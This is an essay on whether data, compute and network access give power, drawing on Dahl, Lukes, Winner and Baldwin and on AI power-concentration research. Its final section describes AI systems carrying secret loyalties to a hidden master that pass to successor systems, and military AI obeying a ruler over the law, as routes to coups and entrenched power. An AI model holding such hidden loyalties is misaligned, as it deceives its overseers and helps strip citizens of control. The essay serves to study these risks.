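# Is information power? What concentrated data, compute and network access give the organisations and AI systems that hold them

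## What "information is power" claims about computers, data and AI

Since the 1960s, people have applied the old saying "information is power" to computers, claiming that whoever controls a society's records and computing machinery gains control over its people. American legislators made this argument about government databases. In the 1980s, computer enthusiasts predicted that cheap machines would instead give power to everybody. The argument is now about the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and to some extent about AI systems themselves.

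In its strongest form, the claim is roughly that an organisation with enough records about people knows what they have done and can guess what they will do next. With enough computers, it can act on those guesses for millions of people at once, without hiring or persuading large numbers of clerks. If everyone's messages and payments also run through its networks, it can see opposition forming and cut the opponents off. On this view, such an organisation could take power without an election victory or a legal mandate, and nobody could dislodge it afterwards. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group takes over a state using AI systems to do work that soldiers and officials might refuse to do.

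Senator Frank Church made this kind of claim in 1975, in a warning that Jennifer Holt quotes at the start of *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* He said that agencies with the technology had to stay under the law, because beyond lay "the abyss from which there is no return". His claim is strong because he said there would be no return. Plenty of institutions abuse their power, but courts and voters can often undo the abuse.

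### Three resources under one word

"Information" here covers three different things.

Data means records about people and things. The holder can gain control by knowing enough about people to single them out, predict what they will do, and tailor an offer or a threat to each one. People who know the records exist may also start to censor themselves.

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, and analysts often measure it in equivalents of one Nvidia H100 chip. It gives its holder power by doing tasks in bulk that would otherwise take a large staff. The holder can also rent capacity to others or refuse to.

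Network access is a position on communication, cloud or payment networks that lets its holder see, route, reach or refuse other people's traffic. The holder gains power by controlling access, and may know very little about the people who use the network.

Different organisations often hold the data, the compute and the network access. A credit bureau has files on millions of people but needs only fairly modest machines. A hyperscaler (a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs very large data centres and rents out computing) may have no right to read what its customers store there. Two organisations can hold copies of the same file without either having less of it, whereas a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. A network position keeps its value only while the people on the network have no way around it. Evidence that data gives control is therefore of little use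 in judging whether chips do, and vice versa.

### What counts as power

Suppose Ana owns a café and gets most of her orders through a delivery company. The company would like her to open on Sundays, but she would rather not.

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance", in the wording that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) quotes. If the company can get Ana to open on Sundays against her wishes, it has power in Weber's sense. The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), made the idea more exact: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He then put a number on it. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing when A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it when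 A does not act. The amount of A's power is

M = p₁ − p₂

Suppose Ana has a 10% chance of opening on Sundays if the company leaves her alone, and an 80% chance if it warns her that closed cafés will drop to the bottom of its listings. Then M is 0.8 − 0.1, or 0.7.

Subtracting p₂ excludes what people would have done anyway. Dahl imagined a man on a street corner who "commands" drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right without him. Prediction can also look like power. If the company correctly forecasts from its order records that cafés near the stadium will open on match days, p₁ equals p₂ and M is zero. It is also not power when things simply go one's way. *Power and luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses the proposal that people who get what they want without trying have luck rather than power.

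Dahl restricted his measure of power to relations among people and human groups. Applying it to an AI system stretches his definition, but only slightly, because the measure does not depend on what A intends. He also found no valid way to combine the range of things A can get others to do, the number of people affected and the change in the probability that they act into one scale. The claim that an AI company is more powerful than a government may therefore have no definite meaning unless we specify whom each has power over and what it can get them to do.

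Other political scientists thought that Dahl's approach, which looked at who won open disputes, missed a good deal. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power has a second face, control of the agenda. If Ana and her neighbours want lower commissions, but the company's forum for café owners accepts questions only about menus and photographs, no dispute over commissions takes place and the company never has to win one. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974, enlarged in 2005), added the shaping of preferences. Ana's dashboard might display Sunday sales in large type but never the hours she works or the commission she pays. If that leads her, after a year, to want to open on Sundays, the company has no grievance to keep off the agenda. Lukes listed the control of information among the everyday means of shaping preferences.

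Bachrach and Baratz conceded that where everybody acquiesces, an observer cannot establish whether the consent is genuine. Dahl's ally Nelson Polsby objected that an analyst who may assign people "real" interests can never be wrong, because any disagreement from those people counts as false consciousness. Lukes answered that claims about such interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can refute, and that researchers should look for the mechanism at work. In Ana's case, researchers would apply Dahl's subtraction to wishes by giving some owners the dashboard and others a plain one, then asking both groups what they want.

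All of this concerns *power over*, which means getting somebody else to do or want something. There is also *power to*, the ability to produce an effect in the world whether or not anyone resists. If better forecasts let the company's riders deliver soup while it is still hot, the company has gained *power to* without affecting Ana's choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists treat *power over* as one kind of *power to*, and others regard them as separate concepts. On either view, having *power to* does not by itself give someone *power over*. An AI system that designs a new drug shows that its owner can do something remarkable, but it takes a further argument to show that the owner has control over patients or governments.

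Holding a resource is also different from having power. Dahl called the resources behind an actor's power its base, and described the base as "inert, passive" until the actor exploits it by some means, such as a threat or a promise. Lukes calls equating power with its resources the "vehicle fallacy", and gives the example of the United States in Vietnam, where military superiority did not amount to power. Inferring who rules the world from chip counts is the same mistake. He calls the opposite mistake, recognising power only when someone visibly uses it, the "exercise fallacy". A capacity can exist for years without use, so seeing no AI company give orders to a parliament does not show that none could.

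### Three rival claims

The company's threat to push Ana down the listings may not depend much on computing, since a wholesaler who bought most of her cakes could threaten her just as well with a telephone and a ledger. *Ordinary institutional power* is influence that rests on law, ownership, money, employment or office, and would exist without the computing. AI companies have a lot of it because they are rich and employ lawyers, so when they get their way, that alone doesn't show that the power came from data or chips.

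There are three competing claims about how computing affects power. The *distinctive-capacity claim* is that data, compute and network access give their holders control that ordinary institutional power of the same size would not. The *reinforcement claim* is that computing strengthens whoever already controls the organisation that adopts it, without giving power to anyone new. The *no-effect claim* is that computing changes efficiency or appearance but not who gets their way.

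We can distinguish these claims by imagining that the café owners' association, which has little money and no legal hold over anyone, receives copies of the delivery company's order records and forecasting software, and the same machines to run it. If the distinctive-capacity claim is right, the association should start winning arguments about commissions. If the reinforcement claim is right, the association should win no more often than before, while the same resources in the company's hands should widen the company's lead. If computing has no effect on power, commissions and Sunday hours should stay the same in both cases, even if deliveries get faster. Each claim may be true in some cases and not others. For example, data might only strengthen organisations that already have power, while a network position gives power to organisations that had none.

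### The National Data Center

The first big public quarrel over the claim in the United States began with a request from economists, which Kraus (2013) recounts in *Statistical Dèjá Vu*. In April 1965 a committee under the Yale economist Richard Ruggles reported that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and that researchers often could not find out what existed. It proposed a national data center to preserve the records and open them to research. Edgar Dunn, whom the government hired to review the idea, concluded that storing the records together would not be enough, because the value lay in matching one agency's records with another's.

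That was what frightened Congress. At hearings in 1966 the proposal's defenders could not explain how their center would differ from a system for compiling dossiers on individuals. Representative Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House inquiry, accepted that nobody intended to compile dossiers, but he worried about what "an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by", once tax, health, credit, school and police files had been added. The writer Vance Packard told the committee that an American Big Brother might turn out to be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency". In August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the center until someone had worked out how to protect privacy, and the government never built it.

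Without a center, nobody could observe whether matched files made citizens more obedient, so the episode could not test the claim. The critics' reasoning leaned towards the view that files reinforce existing power. The *Wall Street Journal* opposed the center, arguing that federal agencies had already harassed individuals and businesses. On that argument, the files would be dangerous because the government holding them could already tax and prosecute.

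Blocking the national center also left the existing records in place. A Senate survey in 1966 found more than three billion records on individuals in federal files. *Nervous System*, a column by the consultancy BRG, describes a 1967 paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which argued that the debate had missed the point. Privacy advocates had felt reassured because records were scattered across unconnected systems and were laborious to collate. Connecting the systems removes that protection, and nobody needs a national center to do it. In 1989, the column adds, a *Business Week* reporter obtained Vice President Dan Quayle's credit report, but a credit report does not by itself give a reporter power over a vice president.

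### Winner's objection

The gap between having the file and having the hold is the subject of Langdon Winner's *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (1984). Winner, a political theorist, was writing against people who expected the personal computer to equalise society. "Mythinformation" was his name for their near-religious conviction that computers and wide access to electronic information would automatically make a better world. He found four assumptions underneath it:

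1. People are short of information.
2. Information is knowledge.
3. Knowledge is power.
4. More access to information strengthens democracy and equalises power.

He argued against the first two that enthusiasts confuse the supply of information with the educated ability to use it. The US Army was turning away recruits who could not read its manuals, and more manuals would not have helped them. His answer to the third was that knowledge can help people act, as when a citrus farmer who knows frost is coming protects the crop, but that it has no "automatic, positive link" with social or political power and sometimes brings only "enlightened impotence". He rejected the fourth because he thought democracy rests on the people's rightful claim to rule and their willingness to act together, and a data network supplies neither. He also argued that a home computer no more makes its owner a match for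 the National Security Agency than a hang glider makes someone a match for the Air Force.

The argument fails at its third premise, which confuses the power to do something with power over someone else. Better schools could repair the second premise, but the third would fail even if the public were perfectly educated. The farmer's knowledge helps with growing oranges, but it gives the farmer no power over the bank that holds the mortgage without some means of making the bank behave differently.

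Winner aimed this argument at optimists, who think computers spread power. It also defeats pessimists, who think computers concentrate power, if they say only "they know everything about us, therefore they control us". That claim makes the same unsupported inference from information to power.

Most pessimists can say more than that, because the holders they fear already have the missing means. Winner was one of these pessimists. He expected large corporations, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and armies to gain most. He cited *Computers and Politics* (1982), a study of 42 American cities by James Danziger and colleagues, for its finding that powerful groups usually adapt computers to keep control (the reinforcement claim). He also feared that "all-seeing data banks" would lead people to give up political activity because passivity felt safest, even if nobody misused the system.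 This seems to be the same step from information to power that he had rejected when the optimists took it. I think his version holds up better, but only because people fear an employer who may sack them or a state that may arrest them. If a public library held the same files and had no way to punish anybody, much of the fear should go.

The distinctive-capacity claim requires that data, compute or network access give its holder power that does not depend on an employer or a state. Winner's objection makes this hard to show for data alone, though a holder who could change what people want would have such power. The objection is weaker for network access, because a company that can refuse a payment or shut down an account can put pressure on customers without knowing anything about them. Compute is harder to judge. Winner's argument relied on a gap between having information and being able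 to act on it, and AI systems that carry out tasks narrow that gap for whoever runs them. An optimist can point out that this includes anyone running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. But Winner's hang glider comparison is relevant here too. If both sides can run the model and one has ten thousand times as many chips, its advantage depends on how much more the extra chips let it do.

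## Why the claim is hard to test, and what a fair test would need

Whether ten thousand times as many chips let a company control anybody is a question of fact, so it ought to be possible to check. Dahl's measure, which put the delivery company's power over Ana at 0.7, goes part of the way. The distinctive-capacity claim is about where that 0.7 comes from, and finding out takes a second subtraction. Imagine the same company with the same money, contracts and lawyers, but without its order records, its machines or its position between Ana and her customers. If that company could still raise the chance of Sunday opening by 0.5, computing accounts for the remaining 0.2. Writing M for Dahl's amount of power,

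D = M (with the resource) − M (without it)

where money and legal authority are the same in both terms.

If D is zero, the no-effect claim is right about Ana. If D is positive, either of the other claims could be right, because both imply that computing adds to a strong company's hold. Telling those two apart requires knowing D for somebody who started with no hold, such as the café owners' association.

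Nobody can observe the same company on the same day both with and without its records. Researchers have to estimate the case that did not happen, called the *counterfactual*, from other companies or other times.

### Powerful organisations buy more computing

An agency with a large budget can afford a data centre, and it would probably be influential without one. An influential agency also finds it easier to get a data centre approved. Power and computing may therefore occur together because money leads to both, or because power leads to computing, even if computing adds nothing to an organisation's power.

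In an invented example, six government agencies each have ten disputes with other departments in a year. There are two agencies at each of three budget levels. An agency's budget alone determines how many disputes it wins, so its large computers have no effect. The budget also roughly determines how many of these computers it buys, except that at each level one of the two directors likes gadgets and buys two more than the other.

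| Agency | Budget (millions) | Large computers | Disputes won, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 30 | 7 | 8 |
| F | 30 | 9 | 8 |

The usual measure of how closely two columns move together is the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. Computers and wins both average 5 here. Multiplying each agency's distance from the average in one column by its distance in the other, and adding up, gives 36. The squared distances add up to 42 for computers and 36 for wins. So

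r = 36 / √(42 × 36) ≈ 0.93

and a straight line fitted to the figures credits every extra computer with 0.86 of a dispute.

The relation between those two columns disappears when we compare agencies with equal budgets. Agency B has the same budget as Agency A and two more computers, but it wins the same two disputes. The pairs at 20 million and 30 million show the same pattern. A consultant who saw only the two columns would miss this and tell Agency A to buy computers.

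Comparing agencies with equal budgets can also hide a real effect. Suppose that computers help agencies win disputes, and that agencies which win disputes get bigger budgets the next year. Agency B's computers would then have moved it from the 10 million bracket to the 20 million bracket, and a researcher who compared it only with other 20 million agencies would remove the effect she was looking for. She needs to compare agencies by their budgets from before any of them bought computers. She also needs to account for anything else that might affect both computer purchases and dispute wins, such as a director who is good at politics.

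### Unused power and willing consent

Suppose a payment network could ruin a newspaper by refusing its subscribers' payments but has never done so, and the newspaper has never printed anything the network would mind. The editors may be afraid, or they may have no interest in covering payment networks. The public record is the same in both cases. *Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen, 2026), a paper on how governments assess their rivals, compares this kind of capacity to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which can make people drunk only if they drink it. An analyst can verify the capacity only through its effects, but the most effective threats are the ones that nobody has to carry out. It would take much more work than counting refusals, but a researcher could look for stories that the editors dropped, or check whether coverage changed after the newspaper found a second payment provider.

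The claim is harder to test if the holder changes what people want. Suppose a news app shows its readers favourable stories about low taxes on apps for two years, and by the end most of them favour low taxes too. They would say so sincerely, and a survey would record consent, just as it would if they had weighed good arguments and agreed with them. Asking what else they might have preferred does not help much, since people under this sort of power, as Kitchen describes it, may be unable to conceive of an alternative. As with Ana's dashboard, the test is to compare them with readers who never got the stories, but there are none once everyone in the country uses the app.

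### Secret records and too few cases

Often the holder also has the only records that could settle the matter. Ana can see that her orders fell after she stayed closed on Sundays, but only the delivery company knows whether it pushed her down the listings and how many orders she would have had otherwise. It has commercial reasons not to disclose this.

AI companies' own test results have a version of this problem. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a small number of laboratories, consortia and other organisations produce most of the serious tests used to compare frontier models, and most of these organisations are tied to the systems they assess through employment, funding or access. The public cannot reliably check whether a good score reflects real capability or a flattering choice of test. Outsiders sometimes obtain internal records through lawsuits and leaks, but these records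 come from holders who failed to keep control of them, so they are an unrepresentative sample for judging how much control holders usually have.

Even with open records, there would be very few cases to compare. Suppose three of the six agencies were chosen at random to receive computers, and each of them then won more disputes than any of the other three. There are 20 ways to pick three agencies out of six, so luck alone would produce this result one time in 20, and no ranking of six agencies could give stronger evidence. With four companies, two of which get the resource, luck would produce the equivalent result one time in six. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their chips are not allocated at random.

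A system that covers a whole country leaves no untreated group for comparison. If the United States had built its National Data Center, there would have been no otherwise similar country where the files stayed separate. Comparisons within a country are also distorted, because the system affects people and businesses that don't use it. A café that never signed up with the delivery company still loses customers to cafés that did, so its takings are not a reliable measure of what cafés would earn if the company didn't exist.

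### Claims that nothing could count against

The claim is hard to test partly because the people making it sometimes count opposite outcomes as evidence for it. Suppose the cafés accept a higher commission, and a critic says this proves the company controls them. The next year the cafés boycott the company, and the critic says this also proves it, because people only fight that hard against somebody who controls them.

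The critic cannot count both compliance and a boycott as evidence for the claim. Suppose a researcher thinks the claim has a 50% chance of being true and the cafés have an 80% chance of complying. If compliance would raise her confidence to 60%, a boycott must lower it to 10%, because 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. If both results would raise her confidence, her initial confidence was too low. The critic can fairly reply that a boycott that collapses, after which everyone pays, is good evidence of power, since this is what Weber's "despite resistance" describes. But then the critic has to say beforehand that a successful boycott would count against the claim.

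Analysts disagree about what power looks like. Kitchen notes that some recognise it in obedience that a state has coerced. Others think a state that has to coerce has already failed, and others again see the deepest power in shared preferences, where no one has to act. Each position is respectable, but a writer who moves between them can find power in anything.

Rob Kling, who spent years studying how organisations used computers, thought that much writing on the subject had this weakness built in. *Reading "all about" computerization* (Kling, 1990) sorts that writing into five genres. Utopian and anti-utopian writers start from what a technology makes possible and present one future as virtually certain. Social realists report what happens in particular offices and classrooms. Social theorists look for ideas that hold across settings, and one idea Kling lists, "reinforcement politics", is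 close to the reinforcement claim. In analytical reduction, researchers examine how far a few defined and often measured concepts account for what happened.

Kling complained that both utopians and anti-utopians chose examples that suited their views. John Sculley of Apple had argued that printing broke the Church's hold on Europe, and that new educational software could have a similar effect. Kling answered that printing presses did not start a cultural revolution by themselves. Italy's political fragmentation had helped literacy to spread, social groups had to mobilise, and the Church fought back with inquisitions and swords. Among the anti-utopians, Abbe Mowshowitz forecast that office automation would gradually reduce many professionals' autonomy, and he dismissed studies of how the results varied as a concern with minutiae. Kling pointed out that professionals might use their position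 to resist, and that some had used computers to make their jobs more interesting. Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* also presents only workplaces where work was degraded, while the wider research found no single direction of change.

Kling trusted the three empirical genres more, but social realists can only observe systems that exist, and they rarely say how far their findings carry over to other places. People who worry about an AI-enabled coup mostly fear something that has not happened, so they have to write in the genres with the weakest evidence. Kling did not think people should stop speculating, because speculation helps to establish what is possible. For everyone else, his own work suggests a better habit, which is to test competing explanations against the same evidence. He and a colleague checked the development history of one company's complicated inventory system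 against three explanations: rational decisions, organisational drift and partisan politics. The evidence fitted partisan politics best, but it could have favoured another explanation.

### Five observations that would separate the claims

If a weak organisation gained control after being given the resource, as the café owners' association might with the company's records and software, that would be a serious problem for the reinforcement claim. The cause would still be in doubt, because gifts of computing tend to come with engineers, publicity and a rich donor, and the company may be giving way to the donor. A failure would be even harder to interpret, because the association may have had nobody who could use the software.

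The reverse case is a strong organisation that loses control when the resource is taken away. This case has the advantage that nobody has to learn anything new. If a court makes the delivery company delete its records and Ana goes back to closing on Sundays, the records were probably affecting her decision, and the no-effect claim is wrong about her. But the reinforcement claim also predicts a weaker company. To favour the distinctive-capacity claim, the company would have to keep all its money and contracts and still be unable to use them to regain its old control. Removing the resource can also disrupt the company's basic operations. Without its machines, it may be unable to deliver any food, and it would lose just as much influence if somebody cut off its electricity. And if Ana has already hired Sunday staff, she may stay open after the records are deleted, even though they did change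 her behaviour originally.

A third sign would be control that grows with the amount of the resource while budget and legal authority stay the same. A steady rise is hard to attribute to one lucky case, and comparing agencies of equal budget is a test of this kind. The test is strict because, at a fixed budget, an agency that buys more computers must have fewer inspectors or lawyers, so its control grows only if the computers add more than the staff they replace. The example in the table above assumes that computers do nothing, but a researcher who found the same figures in real agencies could not rule out that computers and lawyers are about equally good at winning disputes. The test also misses thresholds. One page from a file may be enough to blackmail a minister, and a payment network may have no power over anyone until its last rival closes.

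A fair test would also need to check whether money or law alone could do the same. It could give one café association the records and machines, and another their value in cash, on condition that it spends nothing on computing. If the association with the cash hires canvassers and wins just as often, then money spent another way can do what the computing did. If it wins less often, the distinctive-capacity claim has about the best support it could get. That result would hold only for that sum, though. Ten times the cash or a one-line change in the law might have worked, and no experiment can try every sum and every law.

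Finally, control might reach people who have no legal, contractual or employment tie to the holder. Ana has a contract with the delivery company, so its power over her may always depend partly on that contract. The bookseller next door has no account with the company. If it can use data to work out which message will turn him against a parking ban, and the message works, no contract or wage explains his change of mind. Money might still explain it, because a rich company with no data can buy newspaper advertisements. The tie can also be indirect, as when the bookseller keeps quiet out of fear of the police because he thinks they read the company's files. Failing this test would not refute the distinctive-capacity claim either, since a holder might have remarkable control over its own customers and none over anyone else.

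One experiment could combine most of this. Researchers could take 20 café associations with the same legal standing, give ten of them, chosen at random, the records and machines, and give the other ten the cash. They would watch commissions and the neighbouring booksellers for a year, then take everything back and keep watching. This would be a fair test for café associations, but we would learn rather little from it about a company with a billion users, because some of the powers people fear may exist only at a size that nobody can assign at random.

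### Counting resources instead

Control is hard to observe, and counting computer chips is an easier but unreliable way to measure power. Scholars of international relations spent decades measuring power in a similar way, by counting tanks and steel. *Power Analysis and World Politics* (Baldwin, 1979) explains the problem with this approach. Countries with the most resources repeatedly failed to get their way, which Baldwin labelled "the paradox of unrealized power". One explanation is that they used their resources badly, through lack of skill or will. The other is that their resources were wrong for the situation, as a strong bridge hand can be useless in poker.

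When an actor with large resources loses, Baldwin preferred to say that it held a good bridge hand in a game of poker, meaning that its resources didn't suit the task. Blaming skill or will instead makes the original count of resources impossible to refute, since an analyst can put every defeat down to a lack of nerve. Baldwin argued that nothing is a power resource until we say who is trying to get whom to do what. Nuclear weapons help to deter a nuclear attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the voters with them would be sure to lose. Adding up somebody's wealth makes sense because money converts easily from one economic use to another, but political resources convert badly and have no common unit.

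He expected information to rank near the top for convertibility, along with money, time and a reputation for credible threats, though he thought no political resource came close to money. He also listed information among the resources that can become liabilities. For instance, prosecutors have reason to seek data from a company that keeps complete files on its users.

Proxy measures of power introduce their own errors. Kitchen gives the example of Nigeria, whose reported gross domestic product rose by 89% overnight in 2014 when statisticians revised their method. Many formulas for national power would have shown the country becoming nearly twice as powerful. Spending measures inputs, so waste and corruption increase it. A company's spending on data centres also rises when chips get more expensive, even if it does no more computing. Economists have had a similar problem with monopoly. *Artificial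 Intelligence* (2026), a review of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites Shapiro's argument that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

The most careful proposal for measuring power around AI comes from Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025). They know Baldwin's later work and refuse to give any organisation a single power score. Their unit is a pair, A and B, and they describe A's power over B as a list of six things:

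- **Bases:** the resources A can draw on, such as data, money or expertise.
- **Means:** how A uses them on B, for example by passing a law or withdrawing funds.
- **Scope:** which parts of B's behaviour A can affect.
- **Degree:** how far A changes the probability of each action in that scope, which is Dahl's M.
- **Cost to A** of exerting the influence.
- **Cost to B**, which they describe both as the cost of complying and as the cost of refusing.

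The paper starts with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. These make 12 ordered pairs with six entries each, which means filling in 72 entries, even if each is a single number. The paper suggests that a final version might split the technology sector into ten groups, which would make 156 pairs and 936 entries.

Kim and colleagues recommend deciding what goes into the entries by the Delphi method, which collects expert opinion in repeated anonymous rounds. The organisers recruit people from all four groups, partly through the contacts of those already recruited, and then seek out whoever is missing. The experts first hold an open discussion about whether such an index makes sense. They then answer questions about which groups and dimensions to include, which indicators and data to use for each, and how to handle gaps. After every round the organisers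 report how much support each idea had, and they continue until the answers settle. Anonymity helps because the panel is discussing who has power over whom, and a charity worker may not want to contradict a technology executive in person.

As defined, the index mostly avoids Baldwin's objection, because bases are only one of its six entries and scope is listed separately. The definition also avoids the critic's trick with the boycott, because it counts only changes in B's behaviour in the direction A wants. But Kim and colleagues limit the index to "episodic" power, meaning power that somebody exercises, so the payment network that never had to refuse a payment could score zero.

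Their own first application goes back to counting resources. To show where disparities are emerging, they cite falling hardware costs, growing private investment and the wide availability of capable models. They classify all three as changes in bases, and conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups. That may well be true, but it does not follow from these trends. Cheap hardware and widely available models are also bases for universities and charities, and none of the three trends measures what anyone got anyone else to do.

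The hard part would be filling in the degree column, which requires the probability that B would have acted anyway. Experts can agree on a figure that no one has observed. Indicators can also be weak, and the paper acknowledges that counting an organisation's press releases does not fully measure its ability to set the political agenda. Even perfect entries would give M but not D, because a technology company's bases of power include both money and data. A researcher would still need to find pairs of organisations with equal money but unequal data.

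The index is still a framework without scores. Its designers followed a ten-step handbook for building indices but concentrated on the first step, the theory, and nobody appears to have published a completed version since. Later projects measure related things. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) used questionnaires to ask people in the same four groups how decision makers approach AI in their own domains, and did not try to score the index. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much a language model helps a user who wants to shift power, and states that it does not measure whether power ends up concentrated. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) charts business ties between companies, which is closer to mapping the bases of power.

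The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on AI, but it asked them about risk. MIT's summary of the results, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists power centralisation among the five risks with the most severe expected harms over the next five years. The study defines that risk as a concentration of "power and resources", which combines two things Baldwin wanted to keep separate. One comment printed in the study describes as "fairly conclusive" the share of the S&P 500 stock index that belongs to its ten largest companies. That figure measures market value and doesn't show whom those companies can get to do what.

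## Arguments that AI will concentrate power

Most of the arguments behind specialists' worries about AI and power start from the fact that rulers and employers have always been limited by their need for other people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and workers can strike. If AI systems did those jobs, whoever controlled the systems would have much less reason to care what the soldiers and workers thought.

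### Coups without soldiers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group could use AI to seize a state. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Seizing a state takes the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse.
2. AI systems will be able to do most of the work that these people do.
3. A few people could make those systems obey them.
4. So a few people could seize a state with hardly anyone's help.

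The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Generals can already order a coup, but it fails if the troops stay in their barracks. If machines can't do the troops' work, it hardly matters whom they obey.

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes three ways the third premise could hold. A government might train military AI systems to obey the head of state rather than the law. Someone at an AI company might build a secret loyalty into a system, so that it behaves normally while serving a hidden master, and later systems it helps develop could inherit the loyalty. Or a country far ahead in hacking could break into many military systems at once.

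The three rival claims fit these cases differently. A president already commands the army, so obedient machines would reinforce his power by freeing him from soldiers who might refuse orders. If the head of an AI company, who commands no army, took over a state through loyalties hidden in software she had sold to it, her power would come from the computing, as the distinctive-capacity claim holds.

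The first premise is less solid than it looks. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. So plotters may need fewer machines than one would expect, but they also need the remaining human soldiers to stand aside, and owning machines doesn't obviously achieve that. The whole argument would look much weaker if an air force that had replaced its pilots with autonomous aircraft could not keep those aircraft flying for a week without willing mechanics and fuel crews, because the ground crews could then refuse to cooperate, as pilots can now.

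### Getting rich enough, or keeping people confused

The 80,000 Hours profile describes three routes to concentrated power. Power grabs are one, and the second is economic. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. An organisation that could run AI systems instead of employing people would have to convince fewer people that its plans were acceptable. Automation would also move income from workers to owners, and a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would lose a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and content.

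In the extreme case, one company or country becomes richer than everyone else combined. Suppose a company produces 1% of the world's output, which is more than any company does today, and grows by 50% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would match the rest of the world after about 12 years and produce 99% of the total after about 24. But the company would have to keep the best AI to itself for most of that time. Hadshar thinks a lead might last because AI systems could speed up AI research and so widen the lead. If rivals kept matching each new leader within months, no company or country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way.

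She calls the third route epistemic interference, in which most people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together. Companies might hide what their systems can do, or flood legislators with personalised lobbying. In her hypothetical scenario, a president proposes to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council's economic models, which run on one company's systems, predict collapse if the merger fails. Citizens who consult their own AI advisers, mostly products of the same two companies, hear that the merger serves the national interest.

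This is the profile's closest argument to "information is power", but Hadshar thinks that interference alone probably would not lead to extreme concentration of power. Researchers could look for the effect by comparing people who take political advice from a company's AI with similar people who don't. If both groups were equally keen to regulate that company after several years, the advice would not be having the effect she fears.

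### When states and firms stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a way for most people to lose power without any plotters:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps mostly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
2. AI will replace that labour and thought almost everywhere, because firms and states that keep people in charge will lose to those that don't.
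3. Votes and purchases will not make up for the lost dependence.
4. So people will lose their influence over all three systems, possibly for good.

This argument depends mainly on its first premise. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American GDP has gone to workers for over a century, which shows how much the present economy depends on people. Their evidence that states behave worse when they need people less comes from "rentier states", which depend on income from oil or similar sources. Such a government taxes its people little, so it has less need to bargain with them, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position.

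Governments look after some people whose work they don't need. Most pensioners do no paid work, for example, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues think voting protects people less than being needed does, and that states extended political rights largely because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. They also doubt that paying everyone an income from AI profits would make up for the lost protection, because the payments would give the state new power over people who depend on it and whose taxes it no longer needs.

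Norway doesn't fit the comparison with oil well, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If a country let AI do most of its work for twenty years and its elections still changed what the government did, that would be strong evidence against the argument. To measure any loss of control along the way, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

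"Concentration" may not be the right word for gradual disempowerment. People lose *power to* command resources and shape events, but unlike in a coup, no person or company has to gain *power over* them. Much of the lost influence might pass to AI systems that nobody controls.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could let its owners neglect people, as oil lets some governments neglect theirs. States and companies invest in people because people produce what they need, and if AI produced it more cheaply, they would lose that reason to invest. The argument holds only if powerful organisations treat people decently mainly out of self-interest and if AI can do nearly everything. Drago discusses one obstacle to the second condition in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). Much of what experienced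 workers know is tacit, which means that they have never written it down and perhaps couldn't. If the companies that automated most also spent more than before on training new staff, the curse would not be working as Drago and Laine expect.

### Keeping power once somebody has it

Ordinary coups that succeed are often undone later, when the new ruler's allies turn on him. Stead and Hobbs therefore include permanence in their definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They call a case extreme if AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

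A company with most of the world's AI chips has met at most the first part, and a court or a rival could still take away that advantage.

The replacement of people by AI matters most in the third part. Rulers have always depended on a coalition of generals and senior officials, any of whom might lead a revolt. Stead and Hobbs think loyal AI systems could make that coalition unnecessary. Ordinary people would also lose their leverage once the economy and the army no longer needed them. So the replacement of people, which lets plotters seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, might also help them keep it. Stead and Hobbs add that a society might become unable to function without a particular company's AI, and that values built into AI systems might outlast the people who chose them.

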